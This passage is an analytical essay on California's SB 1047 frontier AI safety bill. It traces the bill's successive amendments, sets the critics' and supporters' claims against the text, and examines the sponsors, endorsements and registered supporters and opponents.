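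The best reply is that the bill's text also limited what those officials could do. Whatever they did to the computing threshold, the $100 million floor would have kept out a model trained with 10^23 operations, which costs far less. An elected Attorney General would have brought the lawsuits, and courts would have decided them. Anyone who wanted a stricter law would have needed another vote in the legislature. The bill's origin was therefore a reason to read it suspiciously and discount its sponsors' reassurances, but critics still had to find a bad clause, as Jeffries did in May.

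People also supported the bill for reasons unrelated to its sponsors' worldview. Aaronson wrote in *In Support of SB 1047* that a person didn't need to be "a Yudkowskyan doomer" to support the bill, referring to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most associated with the fear that a self-improving AI will kill everyone. Others shared Ball's diagnosis but drew the opposite lesson. Alex Hanna, head of research at a nonprofit founded by former Google AI ethics researchers, thought lawmakers had focused too much on existential risk. She wanted them to consider banning facial recognition in criminal investigations, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*.

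### "Lies", "smears" and "apocalyptic"

Wiener told Goldman that the fight reminded him of the Jets and the Sharks, the rival gangs in *West Side Story*. His allies' language could be as harsh as his opponents'. Lovely accused Andreessen Horowitz of "outright lies" and wrote in The Nation that the firm's founders and partners had "brazenly lied" (*California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, 2024).

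The firm falsely claimed that developers would have to prove their models couldn't possibly be used for the hazards the bill listed. The bill's text said that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The same mistake appears in the Reason essay. Whether the firm lied depends on what its staff knew, and Lovely offers little evidence of that. His most damaging detail, from an earlier episode, is that Martin Casado still had the "black box" claim pinned to his Twitter profile months after retracting it.

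The charge is weaker on open source. Lovely counts the warning about emergency shutdowns among the firm's main falsehoods, citing Wiener's assurance that the shutdown duty never covered copies beyond a developer's control. But the wording Jeffries quoted in May could easily be read to include them, which is presumably why Wiener amended it. Opponents had a reasonable case for the warning before the amendment, but not for repeating it unchanged in August.

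Astral Codex Ten quotes a passage that accuses Andreessen Horowitz of a "scorched-earth smear campaign against the bill". "Smear" normally means an attack on someone's reputation, so it is an odd word for false statements about a bill and would suit parts of Chau's newsletter better than the firm's letters.

Supporters of the bill also questioned their opponents' motives. Hendrycks told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content". Lovely pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in the startup of Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who wrote against the bill, and that Lofgren's daughter worked on Google's legal team. Astral Codex Ten speculated about Pelosi's share portfolio. Li should have disclosed the investment to her readers. But her company's funding had no bearing on whether her prediction about open source was right, just as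 Hendrycks's holdings had no bearing on whether the audit requirement was good.

In The Nation, Lovely also applied the word "apocalyptic" to the bill's opponents. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had asked whether SB 1047 would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". He predicted that without open-source AI, startups "will just die", and added, "Seems pretty apocalyptic to me." Chau compared the bill to nuking Silicon Valley three times, and the amended version to nuking it twice. Lovely had a fair point, since people who mocked others for predicting doom were predicting it themselves. Their predictions were never tested because the bill was vetoed.

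In Lovely's view, opponents talked about extinction to distract people from the bill's provisions. Wiener and two of the sponsors' leaders, Teri Olle and Sneha Revanur, told him that they were far more focused on catastrophes well short of extinction. But opponents hadn't invented the link between the bill and extinction. Astral Codex Ten, telling the story from the supporters' side, described SB 1047 as a bill to reduce the risk of "AI-caused existential catastrophes".

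### After the veto

Ball had predicted that if the bill failed, Wiener and the doomers would blame "shadowy billionaires". He was roughly right. The newsletter Transformer published *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, and Astral Codex Ten discussed Newsom's wealthy donors by name. Wiener was more restrained in his own statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, where he called the veto a setback for "oversight of massive corporations".

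By 30 September, Ball had changed his tone. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, an essay for his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he welcomed the veto but called the AI safety movement "a long-term friend" of anyone who wants technology to transform the world for the better. He still thought its model of technological change "often hopelessly naïve", but he said its members had seen the future coming before he had, and called them pro-science and "skeptical of massive state interventions in the economy". In August he had reduced most of their proposals to a demand to be put in charge of AI. Ball wrote that he had been consistent about the movement's value, and a person can admire a community while distrusting its desire for power. Still, someone who had read only his Pirate Wires essay would not have guessed that he considered these people friends.

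Ball was writing partly to prevent a new alliance. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, which has ties to effective altruism, had asked whether people worried about extinction should join unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation in backing a much broader AI bill. Ball called this an "unholy alliance" and suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections or transparency rules. Astral Codex Ten was more open to the alliance. Its author had expected the left to refuse, but thought the fight had shown that "AI doomers are willing to stand up to Big Tech", using "doomers" for his own side without complaint.

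In 2025 Wiener carried a narrower bill, SB 53, focused on transparency and whistleblower protections. Ball, who had by then served as an AI adviser in the White House, put the chance that it would become law by the end of September at roughly 75%, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. A few days before Newsom signed it on 29 September, Ball called it a "victory for reasonable voices" (Zeff, 2025, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*). He had called Wiener an unreliable narrator a year before, so Ball, at least, was willing to judge a bill by its text.

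## What the bill's text required

Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times between 20 March and 22 August 2024, according to the dates at the head of the enrolled bill. Some complaints that were wrong about the August text had been partly right about the February or May text, so a fair assessment compares each complaint with the version that was current at the time.

### The final text

The bill's final text covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices on the day training began. Once prices fell far enough that 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, any further drop would increase the amount of computing a model needed to be covered. A company that fine-tuned a covered model created a new covered model of its own if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

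The bill excluded three kinds of harm from its list of critical harms. A harm didn't count if it came from information in a model's output that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as a recipe in a library book. It also didn't count if the model was part of a larger piece of software and hadn't materially contributed to the danger, or if the developer's conduct hadn't caused or materially enabled the harm.

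Most of the duties centered on the safety and security protocol, which each developer had to write before training began. It had to set out the developer's precautions, its tests, and the conditions under which it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it. The tests had to account for what other people might later do to the model, such as removing its safeguards. The developer had to publish the protocol, with trade secrets and anything dangerous blacked out, and show the Attorney General the full version on request. The bill didn't specify which tests to run or how much security was enough, so developers would largely have written the rules they had to follow.

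Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. After release, the developer had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours and submit a yearly statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior.

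"Full shutdown" meant stopping the training of a covered model and switching off every copy and derivative that the developer controlled. The developer had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters had to identify any customer buying enough computing to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off.

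The yearly audits were to begin in 2026, a year before the state's binding rules for them were due. The whistleblower protection extended to contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers who took concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. It applied even if the employer had broken no law and the dangerous model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover. Developers also had to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and send monthly updates to anyone who used it.

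The Attorney General could have sued for damages and court orders. Developers could have been fined for breaking the safety rules only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations.

The bill would have created a Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations and guidance from the Government Operations Agency, which could reset the computing thresholds from 2027. The bill reserved one of the board's nine seats for an AI safety expert, and others for the AI industry, the open-source community, and specialists in weapons and in infrastructure cybersecurity. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. These rules would have made it hard for the sponsors'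 allies to take over the regulator, though the Governor and legislative leaders could still have chosen sympathetic people for several seats.

The bill's plan for CalCompute, a computing cluster, was much less definite than its other provisions. A consortium of 14 people would have designed the cluster, which would preferably be housed at the University of California, but only if the legislature first provided money for it in a budget.

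### Extinction and loss of control

Neither the bill that Wiener introduced in February (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, 2024) nor the final text contains the words "extinction" or "existential" or the phrase "loss of control".

Both versions open with the same four findings. Two praise California's lead in AI and the technology's potential benefits for medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science. Another warns that AI "not properly subject to human controls" may be used to create new threats, including biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. The last makes the state responsible for avoiding the most severe risks while ensuring that startups and academics can get computing power. The warning is mostly about people using AI to make weapons, and the phrase "human controls" is the closest the findings come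 to describing an AI that escapes its developers' control.

In the bill's operative clauses, one kind of critical harm involved a model acting "with limited human oversight". Developers had to report safety incidents, including a model behaving autonomously in ways no user had asked for and the "escape" of its weights, the trained numbers that make it work. Their safety protocol also had to address the possibility of a model being used to create another dangerous model.

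The February draft barred some developers from beginning training if there was an unreasonable risk that "an individual, or the covered model itself" might use the model's dangerous abilities to cause a critical harm. It also required a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, to set up a committee to advise the Governor on when to declare a state of emergency over AI. Both provisions were gone from the bill by the end of August.

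These duties would have been familiar to someone who feared a rogue superintelligence, and critics were right that the drafters had autonomous AI in mind. But each duty also made sense without that fear. An AI agent with access to payment systems or a power grid could do $500 million of damage through an ordinary malfunction, and it is normal to want an off switch on powerful machinery. The bill would also have been a strange choice for anyone who thought the next large model was likely to kill everyone, because it set no maximum size for models, required no licence, and capped the fine for a first violation at a tenth of the cost of the computing used to train the model.

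Assembly staff linked the bill to extinction more directly than its text did. In its June analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the amended bill "a strong framework for effective oversight" in the face of a loss of control that could end in human extinction, words it took from the AI employees' open letter. Opponents who thought the bill was about extinction could have got the idea from this official, favourable analysis.

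### How the text changed

| Version (2024) | Standard for developers | Models covered | Penalty of perjury | State body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, to qualify for an exemption | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Yes | Frontier Model Division |
| 5 June | "Reasonable assurance" that the model has no such capability, for the same exemption | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Yes | Frontier Model Division |
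| Late June | Reasonable assurance against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with no exemption | As before, plus fine-tuning with at least 3×10^25 operations | Yes | Frontier Model Division, under a new board |
| 19 August | Reasonable care | As before, but fine-tuning must also cost over $10 million | No | Board of Frontier Models |

A "hazardous capability" was an ability to help cause one of the listed harms in a way that would be significantly harder without a covered model. At first, a developer that could reasonably rule out such a capability before training a model was exempt from most of the other duties. In April legislators renamed this exemption from a "positive safety determination" to a "limited duty exemption" but kept the same test. The Assembly committee removed the exemption in June, which made the bill stricter in that respect before it became milder in August.

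Reasonable assurance concerns a result the developer can vouch for, while reasonable care concerns how the developer behaved. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, called reasonable care the more relaxed standard and noted that it was already the default in common law. He also listed the removal of a uniform pricing rule among the August changes. The February draft had required developers that sold access to a covered model to publish their prices and treat customers alike, which was a measure against monopoly with no clear connection to human extinction.

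### Jail for failing to foresee misuse

Y Combinator's warning about jail was based on the bill's perjury clause. The June version required developers to certify every year that they were complying with the law, and an officer who lied in the certificate would have committed perjury. In his open letter of 1 July, Wiener answered that perjury requires knowingly making a false statement under oath, so neither an honest mistake nor a wrong prediction about a model would qualify. He was right, and Y Combinator's warning was false of every version of the bill.

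Andreessen Horowitz largely accepted this point of law in its reply of 2 August, but made a better argument about the certificate. An officer would have had to swear to the "nature and magnitude" of the harms a model might reasonably cause, and to the risk that the company's precautions might fail, both of which are matters of judgement. The firm predicted that nervous companies would pay lawyers to list every danger they could think of, which would make the certificates less informative, and that startups could least afford the lawyers. These would have been real drawbacks, but far less serious than prison for a lack of foresight. The firm had also said publicly that the bill would create criminal liability "in some cases". This was literally true, though Wiener called it misleading because only liars would face that liability.

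The February draft gave the warning somewhat more support. To claim the exemption, a developer had to certify under penalty of perjury, before training a model, its basis for concluding that the model would have no hazardous capability. By 2 April the bill protected developers who made a good-faith error about this and reported it within 30 days of finishing training, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). That protection applied only to the exemption, so it had no use after the exemption was removed in June. In August Wiener dropped the perjury penalty. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which supporters prepared after the August amendments, describes it as the only criminal penalty the bill had ever contained.

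Y Combinator's founders also raised an objection that correcting the facts would not settle. In the letter, as quoted in *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento*, they wrote that responsibility for misuse "should rest with those who abuse these tools". SB 1047 did put part of that responsibility on developers, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it should have.

### Proving that a model is safe

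Andreessen Horowitz's claim that developers would have to prove their models couldn't possibly do harm was also false of the bill's text at the time of the firm's campaign. That text said that reasonable assurance doesn't mean certainty, but amendments had added this statement only on 5 June, one day before the firm's podcast.

Anyone who had formed an opinion in the spring had read a harsher version of the bill. To qualify for the exemption, a developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that a model had a hazardous capability or might "come close to possessing" one, after allowing for a margin of safety and for changes that other people might make. Even with the word "reasonably", this was close to proving a negative. A developer that couldn't do this could still train the model, but its protocol had to give reasonable assurance either that the model would lack the hazardous capability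 or that safeguards would prevent critical harm. So even under the February text, a company could lawfully build a dangerous model if it guarded the model well enough.

The complaint about vagueness is stronger. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the bill never defined "reasonable assurance" except by what it was not. Wiener had already conceded that the language could be improved. The August change to "reasonable care" gave courts a familiar standard. The final text also required them to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

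Reasonable care is a familiar legal standard, but it would have been hard to apply to AI models. Judges can draw on generations of surgical practice to decide what reasonable care means for a surgeon, and nobody had a comparable record of testing whether an AI model could help build a weapon. The firm noted that auditors also lacked standard measures of AI safety. Only a few companies would have trained models this large, so a comparison with similar developers would have depended heavily on what those few did. The four considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could have done well on all of them and still lost in court.

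Making the law more precise would have created another problem, because precise rules for a fast-moving technology go out of date. Y Combinator objected that a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations might not track danger as the technology evolved, and Andreessen Horowitz called the thresholds arbitrary and the standards vague in the same letter. Both complaints can be fair, but fixing one usually makes the other worse.

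### Startups and liability

Wiener wrote that the bill didn't cover startups because it applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. This was nearly right in practice, but the bill didn't exempt startups. A startup that spent over $100 million on computing for a single model would have had the same duties as Google. Andreessen Horowitz replied that many AI startups, including several of its own, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. But the threshold applied to computing costs for a single model, and a company can raise that much and spend it on salaries, data and several smaller models.

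The firm was right about fine-tuning. Under the version of the bill at the time, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations became responsible for the result, regardless of how much it had spent. Wiener's letter mentioned "massive amounts" of fine-tuning in one place but left it out in others. The August amendments addressed the objection by adding the $10 million minimum.

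Andreessen Horowitz overstated the bill's reach. It warned that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and probably GPT-4 already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold. They exceeded that figure in their original training, but the threshold counted only the computing used to fine-tune a covered model. Wiener had said in July that no publicly released model had reached the training threshold of 10^26 operations. The firm also claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way, but the bill put the safety duties on "developers". The Assembly committee's June analysis shows that a person who modified a model became a developer only by using enough computing.

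The fear that the law would spread to cheap models was much better founded under the February draft, which had no dollar threshold. That draft covered any model that could be expected to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As methods improved, a small company might have matched that performance for a few million dollars and faced the same rules as the largest developers. The amendments of 5 June removed this clause and added the $100 million minimum. Wiener said he did this to avoid covering startups by accident.

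Wiener's account of liability was less reliable. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The text already allowed court orders in response to an imminent threat, before any harm occurred. Mowshowitz lists the restriction on fines where there is no harm or imminent risk among the August changes. Wiener also called the new liability much narrower than developers' existing liability under ordinary negligence law. It did cover fewer kinds of harm, but the bill's duties were in addition to existing law.

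The text also doesn't support his claim that a company would gain nothing by leaving California. He wrote that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the bill had no such clause, and the final version doesn't have one either. The firm argued that courts would therefore presume the law applied only within California. But the less the bill reached beyond California, the weaker the firm's constitutional argument about interstate commerce became, though lawyers often make alternative arguments that conflict.

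### Shutdown and open models

The claim that the shutdown rule would ban open models was strongest under the original February definition, which Jeffries was still quoting in May. Opponents used the phrase "kill switch", which Wiener called evocative but misleading. The Senate Judiciary Committee had also used it in April to explain the shutdown clause.

The text of 5 June limited shutdown to computers under the control of the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It also exempted models obtained under a licence offered to everyone on the same terms, which is how developers usually release open models. Later in June, the Assembly committee rewrote the definition and removed this exemption. The new wording applied to "a covered model" and to derivatives "controlled by a developer".

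Andreessen Horowitz noticed in August that the bill's wording about control applied only to derivatives. Read literally, the bill might still have required a developer to be able to shut down a covered model it no longer controlled. This was a weak basis for predicting a ban, because the bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the wording about control covered downloaded copies too. But the gap does mean that Wiener was too confident on 1 July when he said an amendment had made the matter "crystal clear". The drafters added the missing words, "controlled by a developer", on 19 August, which removed any remaining basis for the claim that the shutdown rule banned open models.

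Open-weight developers would still have carried a heavier burden than their closed competitors. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor its use, block dangerous requests, repair weak safeguards or withdraw the model. Developers who publish the weights give up these options and have to take their precautions before release. The final text also required them to take reasonable care that modified versions didn't pose unreasonable risks, and to make harmful acts traceable to the model as far as reasonably possible. The bill voided contract terms that shifted liability to users, including those in a licence.

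A developer would have been responsible for harm that others did with its model only if its own failure to take reasonable care had caused or materially enabled that harm. This would have been a modest burden if tests showed that the model had no dangerous ability. If tests showed that the model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and that people could easily remove its safeguards, the law might well have forbidden its release as an open model while allowing a closed version. Opponents could have made that point accurately without mentioning a kill switch.

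### Three developers

Under the final text, a startup that spent $2 million fine-tuning an open model would have no duties as a developer. A laboratory that spent $150 million training a new model with 2×10^26 operations would have all of them. A company that spent $12 million fine-tuning a covered model would have them only if the fine-tuning also used enough computing power, because the bill set thresholds for both cost and computing.

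| | Startup, $2 million | Company, $12 million, under 3×10^25 operations | Company, $12 million, at least 3×10^25 operations | Laboratory, $150 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creates a covered model | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protocol, tests and shutdown capability | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly audit and statement of compliance | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | No | No | Yes | Yes |
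| Internal channel for whistleblowers | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Largest fine for a first safety violation | None | None | About $1.2 million, if only the fine-tuning counts | $15 million |

The laboratory pays $7.5 million for every 10^25 operations. At that price, the company's $12 million buys 1.6×10^25 operations, about half of the 3×10^25 that would make it a developer. Reaching that threshold would cost $22.5 million. For $12 million to be enough, the price would have to fall to $4 million per 10^25 operations, but the laboratory's own training run would then cost $80 million and fall outside the law. Both could be covered only if they paid different prices, for example because the company did its fine-tuning a few years later. Mowshowitz expected prices to fall far enough by 2027 for the dollar amounts to determine who was covered.

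If the open model the startup began with was not a covered model, as no open model was in mid-2024, the bill would not have applied to the startup's version. If the original model was covered, the startup still would not have had the developer's duties. Mowshowitz assumed that the original developer would remain responsible for the modified version, but the bill's wording is less clear. The final text counted a lightly fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a literal reading excludes the startup's $2 million version. This looks like a drafting mistake, and a court might have corrected it, since the bill called for liberal interpretation. Either way, the original developer would have remained responsible for releasing the model the startup began with.

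For the laboratory, a second violation that caused harm could have cost up to $45 million in fines, plus damages.

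## Who backed the bill and who opposed it

Critics described the backers of SB 1047 as "fringe", which would be accurate if nearly all of them belonged to one small network and few outsiders supported the bill for their own reasons. The description was closer to the truth in June 2024, when the coalition was much narrower than it was in September. In September, with the bill on Newsom's desk, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign policy think tank, noted prominent supporters and detractors in industry, government and civil society.

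### The three sponsors

Dan Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety, which does both research and advocacy. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is the best evidence for calling the Center's leaders doomers in the plain sense of the word. The Center also quoted the statement to legislators in its letter supporting SB 1047, and the Senate Judiciary Committee printed part of that letter in its April 2024 analysis.

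The statement's signatories came from both sides of the debate over the bill. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and both OpenAI and Google opposed the bill.

The rest of the Center's letter was less dramatic. It cited a warning from the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission that AI could cause a financial meltdown, and new demonstrations of AI agents taking hundreds of actions without supervision. It also quoted METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying it was "no longer obvious" that the next models would be unable to cause catastrophic harm. The passage that the Assembly privacy committee printed from the Action Fund's letter in June discussed public safety, national security and startups but did not mention extinction. This slightly supports Chau's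 complaint that supporters had changed their emphasis, although committee staff chose which passages to print.

According to Ball, Open Philanthropy had given the Center nearly $10 million by the time Wiener turned to it. Ball opposed the bill, but Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, so anyone could check his figure. The money is good evidence of a tie to effective altruism, but it doesn't show that Open Philanthropy directed the Center's work on the bill.

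The formal sponsor was the Center's advocacy arm, the Action Fund. American charities can do only limited lobbying, so many set up a separate body to do more. Nathan Calvin, the Center's senior policy counsel, said it had created the Action Fund after "getting lots of inquiries from policymakers", including Wiener. By this account, Wiener approached the Center, or the interest was at least mutual.

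Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice in 2020, when she was a teenager, to fight a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-scoring algorithms, which she worried would be biased. The group later took up the dangers of advanced AI as well, and Astral Codex Ten quotes a description of it as a mass movement of a thousand young people. In the letter that the Senate committee printed, Encode Justice wrote about testing, cybersecurity and national security, and pointed out that President Biden's executive order on AI already covered models of this size.

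Economic Security California Action belongs to the Economic Security Project, which Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes helped start in 2016 to campaign for cash payments to Americans. (Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also co-founded Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, opposed the bill.) Its letter was about monopoly. The group argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control both the cloud computing and the large models that AI startups need, and also own businesses that compete with those startups. It wanted the uniform pricing rule that Wiener later dropped.

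Astral Codex Ten, whose author counts himself among the AI safety supporters, joked that this sponsor "isn't part of our conspiracy". He called it a generic progressive nonprofit that had come up with CalCompute, and guessed that someone had made a deal to combine its wish list with the safety groups'. If so, the deal was made early, because Wiener's September 2023 outline already included CalCompute.

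Ball's essay on the forces behind the bill covers the money and influence of only one of its three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. It doesn't mention Encode Justice or Economic Security California Action. The Action Fund was probably the most important sponsor for the safety provisions, but the other two did more than lend their names. Both also sponsored Wiener's follow-up bill, SB 53, in 2025, along with the Secure AI Project, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Action Fund did not sponsor that bill.

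### Hendrycks, Gray Swan and xAI

Ball called Hendrycks the "intellectual driving force" behind SB 1047. The legislature's records support a substantial role for the sponsors. In June, Assembly staff cited "the author and sponsors" on the purpose of one exemption, which suggests that staff had consulted them because they knew how the wording came about.

The same staff then rewrote so much of the bill that, by late June, "drafted by the Center" no longer adequately described it. They removed the limited duty exemption, added a board, narrowed the definition of a developer, and closed a loophole that would have let a developer escape most duties by copying its own model onto another machine.

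The timing of the audit requirement bears on the dispute over Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan, the startup whose tools might have helped companies comply. The version of the bill that the Senate committee analysed in April required developers to conduct audits "as appropriate" and made accreditation for outside auditors optional. Months after Wiener introduced the bill, the Assembly committee amended it to make outside audits compulsory, starting in 2028. That clause would have been the most valuable one to a compliance business. Hendrycks may still have wanted it, but its late addition weakens any suggestion that he designed the bill around his company.

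Hendrycks's stake was still a real conflict of interest. A person who helps draft a safety law shouldn't own part of a company that could sell services under it, even if he never thinks about the stake, because legislators can't know that he doesn't. Hendrycks was right to divest, though he decided to only after Pirate Wires had reported on the stake.

Supporters exaggerated what Hendrycks gave up. Astral Codex Ten first said that he had given away about $20 million in AI company equity after "trolls" used it against him. According to a correction in a footnote, his stake in Gray Swan was worth far less, and the $20 million was equity in Elon Musk's company xAI, which Hendrycks says he turned down. Refusing the shares removed the obvious financial interest, but Hendrycks, who led one of the bill's sponsors, was still a safety adviser to xAI, one of the few companies likely to train a model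 that the bill would have covered.

### Scott Wiener

Wiener was known for ambitious and sometimes unpopular bills long before he took an interest in AI. He is a leader of the pro-housing YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, and Astral Codex Ten credits him with the law that lets Californians build small second homes on their land. He also wrote a law reducing the penalty for knowingly exposing someone to HIV, which the same blogger thought was crazy. He wrote his 2018 net neutrality law after the federal government decided to repeal the national rules. Ball quotes him explaining it: "Congress won't act. It's why we handle tech regulation in CA."

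Wiener's record suggests a simpler explanation of SB 1047 than Ball's. Wiener had already regulated one technology because Washington wouldn't, so he was likely to write a bill on another. Ball accepts this as half of his explanation. The other half is effective altruism's influence over Wiener, and Ball's evidence for that is weaker.

Ball reports that Open Philanthropy had given around $5 million to pro-housing groups by late 2023, and that $500,000 of it had gone to California YIMBY by the time that organisation sponsored SB 10, a housing bill that Wiener wrote and Newsom signed in 2021. Neither figure includes money paid to Wiener. The grants helped an organisation campaign for more housing, which Wiener wanted anyway. The housing link makes it plausible that people worried about AI could get a meeting with him.

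He also met such people socially. The New York Times reported that the guests at the "A.I. salons" he attended in 2023 were young researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers. They were a small and unusual group of his constituents, but they included entrepreneurs, and attending a discussion is a normal way for a legislator to learn about an industry in his district.

At the June hearing, Wiener told the committee that the first of his bill's two purposes was "to support competition and innovation in AI", according to the transcript published by CalMatters, a nonprofit news organisation. This is weak evidence of his priorities, because a politician presenting a contested bill will naturally lead with its most popular aim.

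### The registered lists

Organisations can write to the committee hearing a California bill, and staff list their names at the end of the official analysis. The table counts the names listed for the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing on 2 April and the Assembly privacy committee's hearing on 18 June. It includes the sponsors and counts each name once, in one category. AI safety groups are nonprofits, research bodies and student clubs, including clubs at Harvard and MIT, that work mainly on the risks of advanced AI. A name that fits no other category counts as a company or investor.

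| Type | Support, 2 April | Oppose, 2 April | Support, 18 June | Oppose, 18 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety groups | 14 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Other civil society groups | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Unions | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Companies and investors | 21 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Trade and business associations | 0 | 9 | 0 | 17 |
| Academic institutions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **41** | **9** | **39** | **19** |

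The totals exclude four organisations that took conditional positions in June. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, which campaign for digital rights and privacy, would support the bill if Wiener amended it. BSA, a software trade body, and California Life Sciences opposed it unless he did.

A few classifications are debatable. Encode Justice counts as civil society because of its origins, and Gladstone AI, which advises on AI risk, counts as a company. Counting both as AI safety groups would raise the number of such groups in June from 13 to 15.

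The June list supports much of the critics' case. A third of the supporters were AI safety groups, and half were companies or investors, nearly all of them small. Only six other supporters were listed, and two of those were sponsors of the bill. Ball described the startups that backed the bill as often aligned with effective altruism, and some did have ties to it. Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, grew out of a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had funded. Some supporters had also called for much harsher laws. According to Ball, Gladstone AI had suggested making it a felony to release open models far smaller than Meta's Llama 3.

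The other four were Indivisible CA StateStrong, a network of progressive activists; the Latino Community Foundation; Chapman University; and the California council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU). SEIU California represents hundreds of thousands of workers and has far more influence in Sacramento than a student club, although each counts as one name. In its April summary, the Senate committee wrote that "a host of tech companies and labor organizations" supported the bill, but it listed only one labour organisation, a council of iron workers.

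The June list no longer included the iron workers, the Future of Life Institute, the Foresight Institute, ForHumanity or the AI company Imbue. SEIU California, Chapman and the Latino Community Foundation had joined. The missing organisations may still have supported the bill but not written again. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, continued to support the bill.

Of the 19 registered opponents, 17 were trade or business associations and two were companies in the insurance business. No AI developer, venture firm or startup had registered its opposition by name, but large companies were represented indirectly through the Chamber of Progress, whose corporate partners include Google and Meta. Y Combinator's letter came three days after the hearing.

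Both lists include groups that acted through coalitions, so the entries are not all independent judgements. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote on behalf of a coalition, which probably explains why the Flasher Barricade Association, whose members supply equipment for roadworks, took a position on a frontier AI bill. On the other side, a coalition that included The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, sent a joint letter. The totals of 39 and 19 show how well each side had organised by June, but they are a poor guide to how many people agreed with it.

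The trade bodies' letters make no accusations about cults or doomers in the passages the two committees printed. In April the trade bodies argued that the federal government was already writing safety guidelines for large models, and that a separate California standard would confuse developers "without commensurate gains in safety". The Chamber of Progress praised CalCompute but complained that the bill would protect incumbents by treating new frontier models more strictly than models derived from existing ones.

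In June the California Chamber of Commerce also objected to the exemption, calling it a "catch-22" because a developer had to decide before training whether its model qualified, but could find out only by training it. Assembly staff agreed that the test was confusing and responded by removing the exemption for everyone, which made the bill stricter.

Committee staff were neither sponsors nor opponents. In their June analysis, they wrote that the bill's requirements were "not onerous" and that the risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines, as well as procedures that developers already claimed to follow. They called such assessments the bare minimum that Californians should expect. The committee was negotiating amendments with Wiener and had reason to present the result favourably, but its staff didn't depend on Open Philanthropy for their income.

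### The endorsements of August and September

The coalition grew a great deal over the summer. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who share a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, endorsed the bill, as did Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. All three have warned that AI could lead to human extinction, so "doomer" in the plain sense fits them reasonably well, but they are not marginal figures in their field.

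Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, also backed the bill. His support was useful because opponents were saying that SB 1047 would destroy open-source AI, and he had co-founded Creative Commons, which helps people share their work freely. Lessig argued that the bill would make open models safer and so more popular with developers. He was already involved in the debate as an unpaid lawyer for the former OpenAI employees who published the open letter on AI risks in June.

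On 9 September at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI wrote to Newsom in support of the bill. Those still working at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta were publicly contradicting their employers, which people rarely do for a small advantage. The signatories also had inside knowledge of the technology. But they were self-selected and came from companies that employ many thousands of people, so the letter can't show what a typical employee thought.

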